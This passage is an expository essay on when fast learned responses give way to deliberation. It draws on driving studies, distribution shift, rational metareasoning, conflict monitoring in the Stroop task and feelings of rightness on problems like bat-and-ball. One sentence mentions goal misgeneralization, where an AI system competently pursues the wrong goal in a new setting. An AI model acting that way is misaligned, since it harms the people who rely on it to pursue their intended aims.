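# When to Stop and Think: Triggers for Deliberation When Learned Responses Meet Unfamiliar Situations

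## Learned defaults, deliberation and the decision to switch

People and machines handle most situations with fast responses learned through practice or training, and only sometimes reason afresh. Researchers in psychology, neuroscience and computer science study what triggers this slower reasoning and whether it starts when it should. The problem is most acute in unfamiliar situations, where a learned response can be wrong but still come as quickly and easily as ever.

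In *Do Familiarity and Expectations Change Perception?*, Martens and Fox (2007) had 12 people drive the same simulated route about two dozen times and recorded their eye movements. The drivers had priority at one intersection on every drive until the last, when the researchers added a new traffic sign and new road markings that required them to yield. The drivers glanced at the sign, but only two of the 12 showed any response to it, and both responded after they had crossed the markings.

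Driving straight on was the drivers' *learned default*, a fast response that past training or practice produces without fresh reasoning. *Deliberation* is slower reasoning, search or planning about the case at hand; here it would have meant little more than reading the sign and working out what it required. A *signal* is a quantity, such as surprise at an unexpected sign, that an agent can treat as evidence that its default may be wrong. A *trigger* is the rule that turns a signal into a decision to deliberate, often by comparing it with a threshold. At least ten of the 12 drives ended in a *miss*, where the default was wrong and the trigger did not fire. In a *false alarm*, the default is right but the trigger fires anyway, as would have happened if the junction had stayed the same and a driver had braked to study a sign that someone had merely cleaned. Lowering the threshold reduces misses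 but increases false alarms, so an agent needs a better signal to reduce both.

The drivers could have given the right answer if something had prompted them to look for it. In a related simulator study, a normal road became a No-Entry road on the last of a series of drives, and several people drove into it. Martens (2007), in *The Danger of Incorrect Expectations in Driving*, reports that an extra yellow sign reduced these errors and a spoken message inside the car eliminated them. These external prompts supplied the trigger the drivers had lacked. According to *The failure to respond to changes in the road environment* (2018), a general warning worked well enough, even without naming the new rule.

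Practice also changes what evidence reaches the trigger. In a study of 28 people who drove a real 18-kilometre route, or watched it on video, 12 times over three days, Martens found that total glance time fell from one day to the next. But Charlton and Starkey (2013), in *Driving on familiar roads*, found that long practice in a simulator left drivers blind to some changes and more sensitive to others. According to a summary in the Association for Psychological Science's *Navigating Familiar Roads May Lead to Driving on "Autopilot"*, they overlooked altered traffic signs and missing buildings but got better at spotting missing lane lines. Lane lines matter to steering, which practised drivers still have to do.

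### Three kinds of unfamiliarity

Machine-learning researchers use the term *distribution shift* for a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it now faces. There are several kinds of shift, and a trigger that works for one may be useless for another.

The simplest kind of unfamiliar situation is a novel input, such as a tram crossing for someone who has only ever driven in the country. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) describes each input by its attributes and calls data unseen when an attribute takes values in use that it never took in training. Such inputs look new provided that the agent registers the attribute, so an agent with a greyscale camera will not detect that a sign has a new colour.

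Broken correlations are harder to notice. The same paper defines them as cases where two attributes were correlated in training, so that knowing one helped to predict the other, but are independent in the new situations. Every part of the scene may be familiar, with only the combination changed. An agent whose default relies on one of the two attributes will see no change in that attribute. The No-Entry road fits this description well. Martens found that drivers entered it even on their first drive, before they could have learned anything about that road in the simulator. Their expectation came from the road's design, which resembled that of roads drivers are normally allowed to enter.

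In the remaining kind, the input stays the same but the correct answer changes. Suppose the authorities reverse the priority at a junction the day before a crew puts up the new sign. Until the sign goes up, the junction looks the same to drivers. In machine learning, this is called concept shift. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) explains that it is so hard to notice because the distributions of inputs and answers can both stay the same while the relation between them changes. Detecting that change takes labelled data, meaning cases with the correct answer attached. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a study of methods that estimate what share of a population belongs to each class, calls concept shift the hardest shift for any system that learns from examples. No such system can be robust to arbitrary changes of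 this kind, so it has to learn again from new information.

A learned default can also miss a change in the stakes. A driver who takes one bend a little too fast every morning may do the same when carrying a friend with a recent spinal injury. The driver knows about the injury, but the habit doesn't depend on that knowledge, so a trigger for deliberation could detect the change only by using information that the habit does not.

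Real cases mix these kinds. In the priority experiment, the correct answer at the junction had changed, but the researchers had also put up a sign that showed the change to anyone who processed it. Without the sign, paying more attention to the scene would not have helped. A signal that measures only how new the input looks can therefore detect novel inputs and some broken correlations, but not a change in the correct answer alone. To detect such a change, an agent needs feedback or a message from outside.

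### What a moment of thought is worth

Around 1990 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out when an ideal agent should stop to think. Their theory, *rational metareasoning*, treats each step of thinking as an action with a benefit and a cost. Tolpin and Shimony (2011), in *Rational Deployment of CSP Heuristics*, restate its central quantity, the *value of computation*. Slightly simplified, it is

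V(S) = E[U(A′) − U(A)] − C(S)

Here S is a step of thinking, A is the action that looks best now, A′ is the action that will look best after S, U is utility, and C(S) is the utility lost because S takes time. The agent does not yet know what S will reveal, so E averages over the possible results, weighted by how likely the agent now thinks each one is. For each result, the formula compares the utilities of both actions using the beliefs the agent would then hold. If thinking could not change the choice, A′ and A are the same action, so the first term is zero and thinking only incurs the loss C(S).

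*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul, Krueger and colleagues, 2017) gives the fuller version, in which the value of a thinking step also includes the net benefit of the steps that would sensibly follow it. Stopping has a value of zero, so the agent keeps thinking as long as some available step has a positive value, then takes the action that looks best.

In the driver example, losses can be measured in arbitrary units. Yielding means a loss of 10 in time. Driving on means no loss with priority and an average loss of 1,000 without it, since some of those drives end in a crash. Reading the sign properly adds a loss of 1 and shows who has priority. If the driver thinks there is a 1 in 200 chance that the priority has changed, driving on has an expected loss of 5, against 10 for yielding, so driving on is the current best action. A driver who reads the sign first will drive on in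 199 cases out of 200 and yield in the other, for an expected loss of 0.05 before counting the reading itself. Reading therefore reduces the expected loss by 4.95. Subtracting the loss of 1 from reading leaves a value of 3.95, so the driver should read the sign.

After two dozen uneventful drives, the driver's estimate falls to 1 in 2,000. Driving on now has an expected loss of only 0.5. Reading the sign would save 0.495 of that, but its net value is −0.505, so the driver should not bother. This calculation is still correct on the day the priority changes, because it uses the agent's own beliefs. When experience has made those beliefs confidently wrong, an agent can calculate the value of thinking correctly and still miss the change. To prevent this, a signal such as a glimpse of an unfamiliar sign has to raise the estimate again.

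The value of reading also depends on the stakes, separately from the chance. If the chance stays at 1 in 2,000 but the average loss from driving on without priority is 10,000, the value of reading rises back to 3.995, even though the road looks exactly as it did yesterday.

### The cost of deciding whether to think

To use the formula exactly, an agent would have to predict what its thinking will turn up before it thinks, and the prediction also takes computation. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) studied this problem for agents such as a Mars rover that must choose how long to plan while a sandstorm approaches. It proved that dividing time optimally between planning and acting is at most polynomially harder than the planning problem itself. In practice, though, the extra computation is too large to ignore, and just setting up the question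 may require running the planner to the end. The agent then has to decide how long to spend deciding whether to think, which takes further computation, and this regress has no natural stopping point.

Choosing what to think about is hard even in simple problems. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) imagine a robot that can dig at one of three sites, for gold, silver or copper, and has five units of time for tests. The best plan is to test for silver first, then for gold if the silver test is positive and for copper if it is negative. This can be checked by hand for three sites, but Conitzer and Sandholm showed that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large instance quickly. It remains NP-hard even when each option needs at most one test and every outcome is worth −1, 0 or 1. Russell and Subramanian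 (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, observe that deciding how to think is often harder than the decision it serves. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), an agent that already reasons well may even do worse with perfect metareasoning than with none, because it reaches the same answer after more computation. An intermediate amount of metareasoning can still do better than either.

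Practical agents therefore use shortcuts that take less computation. A common one is to assume that the next step of thinking will be the last. Lin and colleagues use it but acknowledge that it overlooks later chances to improve the plan. For example, if two steps would change the decision only in combination, each can look worthless on its own.

Crude estimates can work well. In *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (online 2013), Russell says the full expression for his game-playing program is "not that easy to evaluate on the fly", so he approximates it with tables computed in advance. At Othello, the program won six of eight games against a standard search that looked six moves deep, and it examined about 76,000 positions compared with the standard search's 4.6 million. Tolpin and Shimony worked on constraint problems, puzzles in which a program must assign values to many variables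 without breaking any rule. They used a slow procedure to estimate which choices left the most solutions open, and a rough formula to predict when the estimate would be worth the time it took. On 14 benchmark problems, the program that followed the formula ran the procedure about a tenth as often as one that always ran it, and finished in 45% of the time on average.

Both successes depended on earlier experience with the same sort of problem. Russell's program used statistics from Othello positions. Tolpin and Shimony set the constant in their formula by trying a range of values on the benchmarks, then applied it to randomly generated puzzles, where it again saved time. Both results provide little evidence about how well such an estimate would work if the kind of problem changed.

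### Two systems, or two ways of working

Psychologists often call the fast and slow modes System 1 and System 2. Keith Stanovich coined the terms and Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made them popular, though Stanovich later gave them up, as the essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* recounts. The labels are convenient for describing two kinds of processing, but the theory that the mind has two separate systems is disputed. Some critics hold that a single set of rule-based processes explains both intuitive and deliberate judgement.

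The psychologist Wim De Neys accepts the contrast between intuition and deliberation, but *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2022) argues that critical assumptions of the popular models are poorly conceived. One is exclusivity, the idea that certain responses, typically the logically correct ones, can come only from deliberation. De Neys also criticises the standard accounts of how people switch between the two modes. The process that detects trouble has to belong to the fast mode, because if slow reasoning were already doing the detecting, there would be nothing left to switch on. Computer scientists face the same regress, and in both cases the trigger must be quick and undemanding.

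Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, trained artificial agents to choose repeatedly between a fast learned policy and a slower planner. The trigger that makes this choice has to work without search, which would use up the time that the fast policy saves. They also withheld the raw state of the environment from the trigger, because it would then have the same difficulty with unfamiliar states as the fast policy. Instead, the trigger receives a measure of the fast policy's uncertainty, the distance to the goal and a record of recent choices. It is unclear whether this removes the difficulty, since the uncertainty measure comes from networks that learned on familiar tasks.

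Any proposed trigger should be judged by what it can detect with the time and computation the agent can spare, and by whether it keeps working after the change that makes the default fail. If it doesn't keep working, the agent can still deliberate at fixed intervals, whether or not anything seems wrong, but this requires extra thinking.

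## Conflict between responses as a signal for control

A situation often activates more than one learned response, and the conflict between them is a signal an agent can detect without reasoning. Psychologists first described how learned responses compete to control action, then proposed that the brain measures this competition and uses it to decide when to exert more control.

### Schemas and the supervisory system

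In *Attention to Action*, Norman and Shallice (1980) tried to explain how people carry out long sequences of action with little attention, and why some actions still demand it. Their basic unit is the *schema*, a stored routine for a piece of behaviour. Most schemas lie dormant in memory. Selecting a broad schema such as driving activates component schemas such as steering, stopping and overtaking, each with its own activation value. Each component also has *trigger conditions* (not triggers for deliberation), which specify when its action is suitable. The better the scene matches these conditions, the more activation the schema gains, so a red light raises the value for stopping. Once a schema's activation passes a threshold, the schema controls action until it reaches its goal or something interrupts it.

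Active schemas often need the same hand or the same part of memory. Norman and Shallice call the process that resolves these conflicts *contention scheduling*. Competing schemas inhibit one another, which magnifies any difference in their activation until one passes its threshold and the others fall back. When a skilled typist types "very", the schemas for "v" and "r" compete because both letters need the left index finger, while the middle finger is free to start towards the "e". This process only selects among learned defaults and involves no reasoning.

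A supervisory system above it can plan and can draw on information from several schemas at once. This system controls action only indirectly, by adding activation to some schemas and removing it from others, and the activation values return to normal when it stops. A strong enough habit can therefore override it. The standard example is the Stroop task, in which people must name the ink colour of a colour word. When the word "red" appears in green ink, the habit of reading interferes with saying "green".

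Norman and Shallice list five kinds of task that seem to need supervision: planning or making decisions, troubleshooting, carrying out poorly learned or novel sequences of actions, doing things that people judge dangerous or technically difficult, and overcoming a strong habit or resisting temptation. The list comes mainly from introspection. On their account, contention scheduling alone would be likely to produce an error in all five.

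Everyday slips provide some evidence for this. One man, on his way to the garage to drive to work, stopped to put on his Wellington boots and gardening jacket. William James described someone who went to the bedroom to change for dinner but undressed and got ready for bed. In each case, the surroundings or a first step shared by two routines activated a familiar routine more strongly than the intended one, and supervision did not intervene.

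Patients with damage to the frontal lobes make similar errors on a larger scale. In the Wisconsin card-sorting test, people sort cards by colour, shape or number and must discover the rule from feedback. When the rule changes, these patients tend to continue with the old one even after the examiner tells them they are wrong. They also do badly on the Stroop task, yet they are unusually distractible. Norman and Shallice attribute both the rigidity and the distractibility to a loss of supervision. Without it, nothing inhibits a schema that is much stronger than the rest, and when several are about equally strong, small changes in the scene determine which one is selected.

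Cooper's *Extending the Contention Scheduling Model of Routine Action Selection* turned the account into a computer program that sorts the cards. The program's minimal supervisor gives extra activation to whichever sorting rule recent feedback favours. In a typical run with good settings, the program sorted about 55 of 64 cards correctly and made all its errors after a change of rule. When negative feedback inhibited a failed rule only weakly, the program kept using that rule, much as frontal patients do, but it matched the detailed scores of patient groups only modestly. The supervisor's task is also easier than a real one's, because the experimenter marks every card right or wrong and the program never has to detect a problem without that feedback.

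### The missing trigger

Outside a test with constant feedback, some event must trigger the supervisory system, but Norman and Shallice do not specify which. Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001), in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, found the same gap in most theories of the time. They wrote that without an account of how the need for control is detected, control remains "a sort of homunculus that 'just knows' when to intercede". A homunculus is an imagined little person inside the head, whose own intelligence then needs explaining.

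They proposed that the brain monitors *conflict*, the simultaneous activation of incompatible responses, and strengthens control when conflict rises. They found hints of this idea in earlier work, including Norman and Shallice's theory and Soar, a problem-solving program that starts to search when it reaches an impasse. By control, they mean adjusting attention and response bias to keep a task on course. This is broader than deliberation, so more control may mean only concentrating harder on the ink.

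To measure conflict, Botvinick and colleagues began with criteria from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. Conflict should grow with the activation of the competing responses and with their number, and it should be greatest when they are equally active. A quantity called Hopfield energy, from the theory of neural networks, meets these criteria:

E = −Σ aᵢ aⱼ wᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of two units that represent responses, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between them, and the sum runs over pairs of units. Incompatible responses inhibit each other, so their weight is negative and the minus sign makes the energy positive.

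If two responses are joined by a weight of −1 and the pair is counted once, the energy is the product of their activations. Activations of 0.9 and 0 give an energy of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 0.81. Adding a third response at 0.5 to the second case, with the same weights, would raise the energy from 0.25 to 0.75, because there would then be three pairs.

A single strong response produces no conflict, whether it is right or wrong, and this matters most in unfamiliar situations. The drivers who missed a change of priority on a familiar route would have had no conflict to detect if "drive on" was the only active response. The new sign could create conflict only if they processed it and it activated "yield". Conflict would also fail to reveal goal misgeneralization, in which an AI system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new setting, if no rival action was active.

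Botvinick and colleagues describe an early self-driving vehicle that used conflict between responses to decide when to seek guidance. Dean Pomerleau used a neural network to steer the vehicle from camera images. On an ordinary road, activity across the network's output units formed a single smooth hump centred on one steering direction. At a fork, the two roads activated different directions and distorted the hump. Pomerleau measured the distance between the actual output and the nearest ideal hump, and a large distance triggered a request for steering guidance from elsewhere. This method needs no map of where the forks are, but it cannot detect an error when the network settles on a single wrong direction. A perfectly shaped hump pointing into a ditch would also have a distance of zero.

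### From conflict to stronger control

Botvinick and colleagues tested the measure by adding one unit to an existing neural-network model of the Stroop task, without changing the model's settings. The new unit computed the energy among the model's responses. In this model, one pathway runs from the word and another from the ink colour to the same response units, and a unit representing the colour-naming task supports the colour pathway. Conflict was highest when word and ink disagreed. Brain-imaging studies had found the same pattern in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and the researchers suggested that this region monitors conflict.

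They then let conflict change the strength of control from one trial to the next:

C(t+1) = λC(t) + (1 − λ)(αE(t) + β)

C(t) is the strength of control on trial t, and E(t) is the conflict on that trial. The constants α and β set the scale, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly control changes. In the Stroop model, C determines the input to the colour-naming unit, so a run of difficult trials strengthens the model's focus on ink colour and a run of easy ones weakens it. Control varies by degree, with no threshold at which it switches on. With λ at 0.95, the value used for this task, the influence of any one trial takes about 14 further trials to fade by half.

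In an experiment by Tzelgov and colleagues, people suffered less interference from mismatched words when those words made up 37.5% of trials than when they made up 12.5%, and the loop reproduced this effect. Versions of the loop also reproduced how people slow down and become more accurate after an error, and how they resist distraction better just after a distracting trial. Botvinick and colleagues chose the constants to fit each set of data, so the results show that a conflict loop could produce the behaviour but are weaker evidence that the brain contains one.

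In all these simulations, the appropriate kind of control was fixed in advance. The Stroop model can increase its attention to ink color because its instructions already specify that ink color is relevant. The level of conflict determines how much the model increases that attention, but would not reveal that the task had changed. The paper notes that a signal that also recorded which responses were in conflict could in principle guide the choice of control as well.

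Conflict can also arise too late to prevent an error, though it can still make the next response more careful. In a related model, most of the conflict on error trials came after the response. The model had answered too early, and as it continued to process the stimulus, the correct answer became active alongside the wrong one. The signal therefore depends on the correct answer becoming active. A brain wave called the error-related negativity usually accompanies fast errors, and Botvinick and colleagues attribute it to this late conflict. In one experiment, people had to wait two seconds before responding, and their errors produced no such wave. The proposed explanation is that the competition had probably ended by then. If so, people who have already settled on a wrong answer can give it without any warning from conflict.

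Practice can also resolve the competition between responses. In a 1994 study by Marcus Raichle and colleagues, people saw nouns and had to produce a suitable verb for each. The anterior cingulate was active at first, but after several passes through the same list the researchers could no longer detect that activity. A new list brought it back. Other researchers found more activity for nouns that suggest several verbs about equally than for nouns with one obvious verb. These findings fit the conflict theory, since rehearsal makes one response dominant.

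These results are less encouraging for triggering deliberation in a changed environment. Rehearsal did no harm in the verb task because a suitable verb stayed suitable. If the correct answers had changed without any visible sign, the rehearsed verbs would presumably have come just as easily, with just as little conflict. The signal depends on how settled a response is, which is related to its accuracy only as long as what was learned in practice still applies.

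When rival responses are active, though, conflict has an advantage over errors and pain as a signal because it can occur before anything has gone wrong. Psychologists of reasoning have looked for a similar early signal in conflicts between intuitive answers.

### The expected value of control

Conflict can suggest that more control would help, but not whether the improvement would be worth the effort. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The Expected Value of Control*, built the earlier theory into a calculation of costs and benefits:

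EVC(signal, state) = Σ Pr(outcome | signal, state) × Value(outcome) − Cost(signal)

In this formula, "signal" means a command that control sends to the rest of the brain, such as "attend strongly to the ink". Conflict is an input to the decision that produces this command. "State" covers the surroundings and the person's condition. For each possible command, the formula multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability, adds the results and subtracts the cost of the command. An outcome's value includes its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what the best later choice of control could earn. The theory proposes that the brain selects the command with the highest total.

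Suppose that a correct Stroop response earns 10 points, that an error earns nothing, and that later trials don't matter. Weak control gives a 70% chance of success, and its effort subtracts 1 point. Strong control gives a 95% chance, and its effort subtracts 4. Weak control is then worth 7 − 1 = 6 points and strong control 9.5 − 4 = 5.5, so weak control is better. If the reward doubles to 20 points, weak control is worth 13 and strong control 15, so strong control is better even though the conflict between the word and the ink color is the same.

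The theory therefore covers changes in the stakes, which a measure of conflict alone would miss. It also separates the *identity* of a control command, meaning what to control, from its *intensity*. Conflict is one of several sources of information in the theory, along with slow responses, errors, negative feedback and pain. The theory also counts mental effort itself as a reason against exerting control. Shenhav and colleagues cite experiments in which people avoided tasks that demanded control and, within limits, gave up rewards to do so.

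The formula, like the value of computation, depends on the agent's own estimates, so an agent that is wrongly certain its habitual response will succeed will see no benefit in extra control.

### What does the anterior cingulate represent?

Shenhav and colleagues proposed that the dorsal (upper) part of the anterior cingulate monitors the information needed for the calculation and selects the command, while other regions carry it out. Researchers still dispute whether the region does this, or even whether it monitors conflict.

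Some of the best evidence in favour comes from patients about to undergo cingulotomy, an operation that removes or destroys a small part of the cingulate. Sheth and colleagues (2012) recorded from single neurons there during a Stroop-like task and found that firing rates changed with conflict. Before the operation, the patients responded faster on a high-conflict trial if the previous trial had also been high in conflict. Afterwards this adjustment disappeared, which suggests that the region helps to cause it. The recordings don't fully match earlier imaging studies, which found more activity when a high-conflict trial followed an easy one, whereas the neurons fired more when it followed another high-conflict trial. Discussing the study, Shenhav and colleagues suggest that imaging had picked up the monitoring of conflict and the recordings had picked up the choice of control, but they leave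 open why the two methods would pick up different processes.

Recordings from other animals and tasks are less supportive. In *Dorsal Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Heilbronner and Hayden (2016) report that evidence for conflict signals is plentiful in imaging but "scant and inconsistent" in single neurons. They list several studies that looked for such neurons and failed to find them. Some researchers think the imaging signal is a by-product of other processing, which rises with effort but does not regulate behavior. Heilbronner and Hayden propose that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex links the current context to a strategy.

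High-conflict trials also take longer, and activity in the medial frontal cortex, which includes the anterior cingulate, rises with reaction time. *A thin line between conflict and reaction time effects* (2024) points out that the usual comparison of difficult and easy trials therefore confounds conflict with reaction time. Shenhav and colleagues had already answered an earlier version of this objection by citing experiments in which cingulate activity did not rise, or even fell, as reaction time increased. These results count against the view that reaction time alone explains the activity, but they do not remove the confound from studies that never separated the two effects.

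Evidence from brain injury poses a stronger challenge. In *Cognitive control & the anterior cingulate cortex*, Cipolotti, Mole and colleagues (2024) studied 176 patients with damage to particular parts of the brain. They found that Stroop performance depended on the outer part of the left frontal lobe, and found no evidence that it depended on the anterior cingulate. Adding information about cingulate damage made their statistical model worse. In the same patients, the ability to list words beginning with a given letter did depend on medial areas, including the cingulate, so the absence of an effect on Stroop performance was not simply due to a lack of suitable patients.

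This result conflicts with the cingulotomy finding less directly than it first appears to, because Cipolotti and colleagues measured overall Stroop performance, while Sheth and colleagues measured adjustment from one trial to the next. A patient who could no longer adjust might still score well by concentrating steadily throughout. Cipolotti and colleagues reject this explanation, arguing that damage to either function should lower the overall score. Their result at least makes it hard to maintain that people need the anterior cingulate to cope with conflict.

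Newer work has not settled what the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) does. *ACC representations of reward-driven motivation over hierarchically-organized behavior* (2025) describes its function as still under "vigorous debate" and reviews evidence that it registers rewards or events that differ from expectation. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* (2026) disputes an experiment in which researchers concluded that learning models explain cingulate responses better than their control model did. Conflict signals also may not be confined to one region. In *Conflict detection and resolution in macaque frontal eye fields*, Yao and Vanduffel (2024) recorded from neurons in another frontal area in two monkeys and found responses to conflict about 100 milliseconds after the cue that caused it, much sooner than expected from human brain-wave studies.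 A signal this early could be fast enough to trigger deliberation, wherever the brain uses it.

The location matters less to a theory of triggers than Cipolotti and colleagues' other objection, that conflict cannot be defined independently of the whole system, including the controller it is supposed to alert. In the Stroop task, for example, people who see a mismatched colour word without any instructions invariably read the word, as Shenhav and colleagues note. Naming the ink competes seriously with reading only when control is already supporting it. In the simulations, weakening that support increased conflict, which is why conflict can indicate that control is too weak. But this relation presumably no longer holds when the support disappears altogether, because someone who has forgotten the instruction to name the ink will read the word aloud without hesitation and with little conflict.

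## Feelings of rightness and the detection of reasoning errors

In the Stroop task, people know from the instructions which response to suppress. Most reasoning problems come with no such instructions, and a wrong answer can come to mind first and seem complete. The standard example is the bat-and-ball problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05.

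Checking the answer takes one addition, and most people who get the problem wrong are able to solve it. To find out why only some people check, psychologists have mainly studied how right the first answer feels and whether it conflicts with another answer.

### How right an answer feels

Thompson (2010) proposed in *Instinct vs Reason* that an intuition has two parts, an answer and a judgement of how right that answer feels. Thompson called this judgement the *feeling of rightness* and argued that it determines how likely a person is to think further.

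The feeling of rightness concerns the first answer that comes to mind. Ackerman and Thompson, in *Meta-Reasoning*, distinguish it from *final confidence*, a person's estimate of the probability that the answer they settle on is correct, and from a *feeling of error*, the sense that something has gone wrong. Someone who finds "10 cents" fairly convincing, then reconsiders and answers "5 cents" with near certainty, has a moderate feeling of rightness about the first answer and high final confidence in the second. Someone else might write "10 cents" and immediately sense a mistake without knowing what it is. Ackerman and Thompson leave open whether this feeling of error is just a very weak feeling of rightness. It is also unclear whether it triggers deliberation, because the experiments that measured it did not let people correct their answers.

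Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook introduced the *two-response method* in 2011 to test whether the feeling of rightness affects whether people deliberate. People first give the answer that comes to mind, as fast as they can, and rate how right it feels. They then see the problem again and take as long as they like to give a final answer. Researchers infer how much people deliberated from the time they spend on the final answer and whether it differs from the first. They often add a deadline or a distracting memory task to the first stage to make it harder to reason before answering.

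In the 2011 experiments, answers that came faster felt more right, and people were less likely to reconsider answers that felt right. Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023) found the same pattern in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, where 40 students judged 48 syllogisms (short arguments with two premises and a conclusion). Students rated how right their first answers felt on a seven-point scale, and the average was 3.86 for answers they later changed and 5.35 for those they kept. Students spent about 20 seconds rethinking when they changed an answer and 11 seconds when they didn't.

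The students' feeling of rightness predicted when they would deliberate, but deliberating hardly improved their accuracy on these problems. On trials with a normal computer mouse, 62.7% of first answers and 63.1% of final answers were correct, where guessing would have given 50%. The students changed about 15% of their answers on these trials, so they must have changed nearly as many from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

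### Why quick answers feel right

The main known influence on the feeling of rightness is *fluency*, the ease with which an answer comes to mind. People tend to answer easy problems quickly, so speed is a convenient sign that an answer is correct. But speed is misleading when an answer comes quickly for some other reason. For example, $1.10 splits so naturally into $1 and 10 cents that "10 cents" comes to mind whether or not it is the right answer.

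Ackerman and Thompson describe an experiment in which people judged proposed solutions to anagrams, equations and word puzzles. Participants accepted a solution more often when it appeared 50 milliseconds after the problem than when the delay was 150 or 300 milliseconds, whether or not it was correct. The researchers controlled the delay, so this is evidence that speed itself makes answers seem true.

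Stewart and colleagues tested whether the feeling of rightness depends on how fast people think of an answer or how fast they deliver it. On half the trials they slowed the computer mouse, which added about three seconds to the first response. The average feeling of rightness was 5.10 with the slow mouse and 5.12 with the normal one, so the feeling seems to depend on how fast people think of the answer. But the correlation between rightness and the time students took to start moving the mouse was only −0.17. That time explained about 3% of the variation in the feeling, so other cues may also contribute.

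Some of those cues are misleading. People judge the anagram HIWEN to be easier than HNWEI, presumably because they can pronounce it, but pronounceable anagrams are harder to solve. People are also more confident when reasoning about familiar material, although familiar content can make their reasoning worse by bringing in irrelevant background knowledge. Researchers can raise confidence by showing people some of the material beforehand.

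A trigger that relies on fluency will therefore miss wrong answers that come quickly and raise false alarms over right answers that come slowly. This weakness is serious when a new situation resembles an old one, because the learned default still comes quickly. Even a little practice can strengthen the feeling of rightness. Between the first and second halves of the syllogism experiment, the average rating of that feeling rose from 4.98 to 5.24, and rethinking time fell from 13.7 to 10.0 seconds.

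### Do people notice their own errors?

People might still be suspicious of an answer that comes quickly if it clashes with something else they know. To test for this, researchers give people a conflict version of a problem, in which the tempting answer is wrong, and a control version, in which it is right. In the control version of the bat-and-ball problem, for example, the bat simply costs $1, so the ball does cost 10 cents. If people who fall for the conflict version are slower or less confident than people who solve the control version, they must have registered some difference between the two.

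De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (2011), in *Biased but in Doubt*, gave 247 students problems about a person drawn at random from a group. In one conflict problem, the group contained 995 women and five men, and the person drawn, Jo, was finishing an engineering degree and liked loud music and beer. The description suggests a man, but the numbers make a woman more likely. The control version had 995 men and five women, so the description and the numbers both suggested a man. Students solved 20% of the conflict problems and 95% of the controls. When they got a conflict problem wrong, they were about 10% less confident than on the controls.

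The effect remained when the researchers looked only at the first problem each student solved, so it did not depend on students learning to compare the versions. A second experiment used the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge someone more likely to be an accountant who plays in a rock band than to play in a rock band at all. Confidence fell by a similar amount, although the effect on the first problem alone was only marginally significant. People seem unable to explain their doubts. In an earlier think-aloud study, participants who chose the tempting answer hardly ever mentioned the size of the groups.

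*Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity* (2013) found the same loss of confidence on the bat-and-ball problem. PsyPost's *We know when we're being lazy thinkers* reports that 21% of participants solved the standard problem and 98% solved a control version about a magazine and a banana. Participants who got the standard problem wrong were much less confident in that answer than in their answer to the control.

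These doubts were usually too weak to make people reject the answer. In a third experiment by De Neys and colleagues, 16-year-olds who got their first group problem wrong were still 67% confident on average, compared with 82% on the control. *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, a study of trick questions like the bat-and-ball problem, describes people who get them wrong as overconfident despite any doubts. The 2011 experiments are good evidence that people detect conflict, but not that detecting it makes them deliberate, because the experiments measured confidence after people answered and allowed no second attempt.

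It is also unclear what people detect. De Neys and colleagues prefer the view that people sense their answer is unwarranted but fail to suppress it. They acknowledge that people may instead weigh both answers and find the correct one less persuasive. On that view, lower confidence reflects a close decision and need not involve awareness of error. *The influence of conflict monitoring on meta-reasoning and response times* fits the second view, since people in its two experiments were slower and less confident on conflict problems whichever answer they gave. Such a signal would indicate that a problem is tricky but not which answer is wrong.

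Critics have questioned how general the effect is. Brisson, Schaeken and colleagues (2018), in *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity*, list several objections: the two versions of a problem may differ in content as well as in conflict, people may err because they misread the problem rather than because they fail to override an intuition, and detection may occur only when the contrast is exaggerated or the principle is simple. To test the last objection, they used valid and invalid arguments of differing complexity. For example, "All dogs have legs, Labradors are dogs, so Labradors have legs" is valid, while "All dogs have legs, Labradors have legs, so Labradors are dogs" is invalid even though its conclusion is true.

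On the simpler valid form, people took an average of 8.2 seconds to wrongly reject a conclusion, compared with 6.0 seconds to correctly accept one on the control problems. Brisson and colleagues interpret this delay as a sign that people detected a conflict. On the simpler invalid form, people took 5.6 seconds to wrongly accept a believable conclusion and 7.0 seconds to correctly reject an unbelievable one. The more complex forms showed the same difference between valid and invalid arguments, so validity mattered more than complexity. But in all these comparisons, people took longer to reject a conclusion than to accept one. If people are generally slower to reject conclusions, or to respond to unbelievable ones, the delay on valid arguments may not be a sign of conflict detection.

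More recent work has extended the debate to questions with a false premise, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people answer "two" without noticing that the question should name Noah. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) ran three two-response experiments and concluded that the usual explanation, that people are insensitive to the error and only deliberation can correct it, needs revision.

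### The switch problem

Conflict can trigger deliberation only if the conflicting answers are present before deliberation begins. De Neys argues that the traditional view of fast and slow thinking makes this impossible. Dewey, in *Categorizing Judgments as Likely to be Selected by Intuition or Deliberation*, reconstructs the argument for the bat and ball problem as follows.

Suppose that fast thinking can produce only "10 cents" and that only deliberation can produce "5 cents". Deliberation stays off until a trigger starts it, and that trigger must itself be fast. If the trigger responds to a conflict between the two answers, deliberation never starts, because there is no conflict until deliberation has produced "5 cents".

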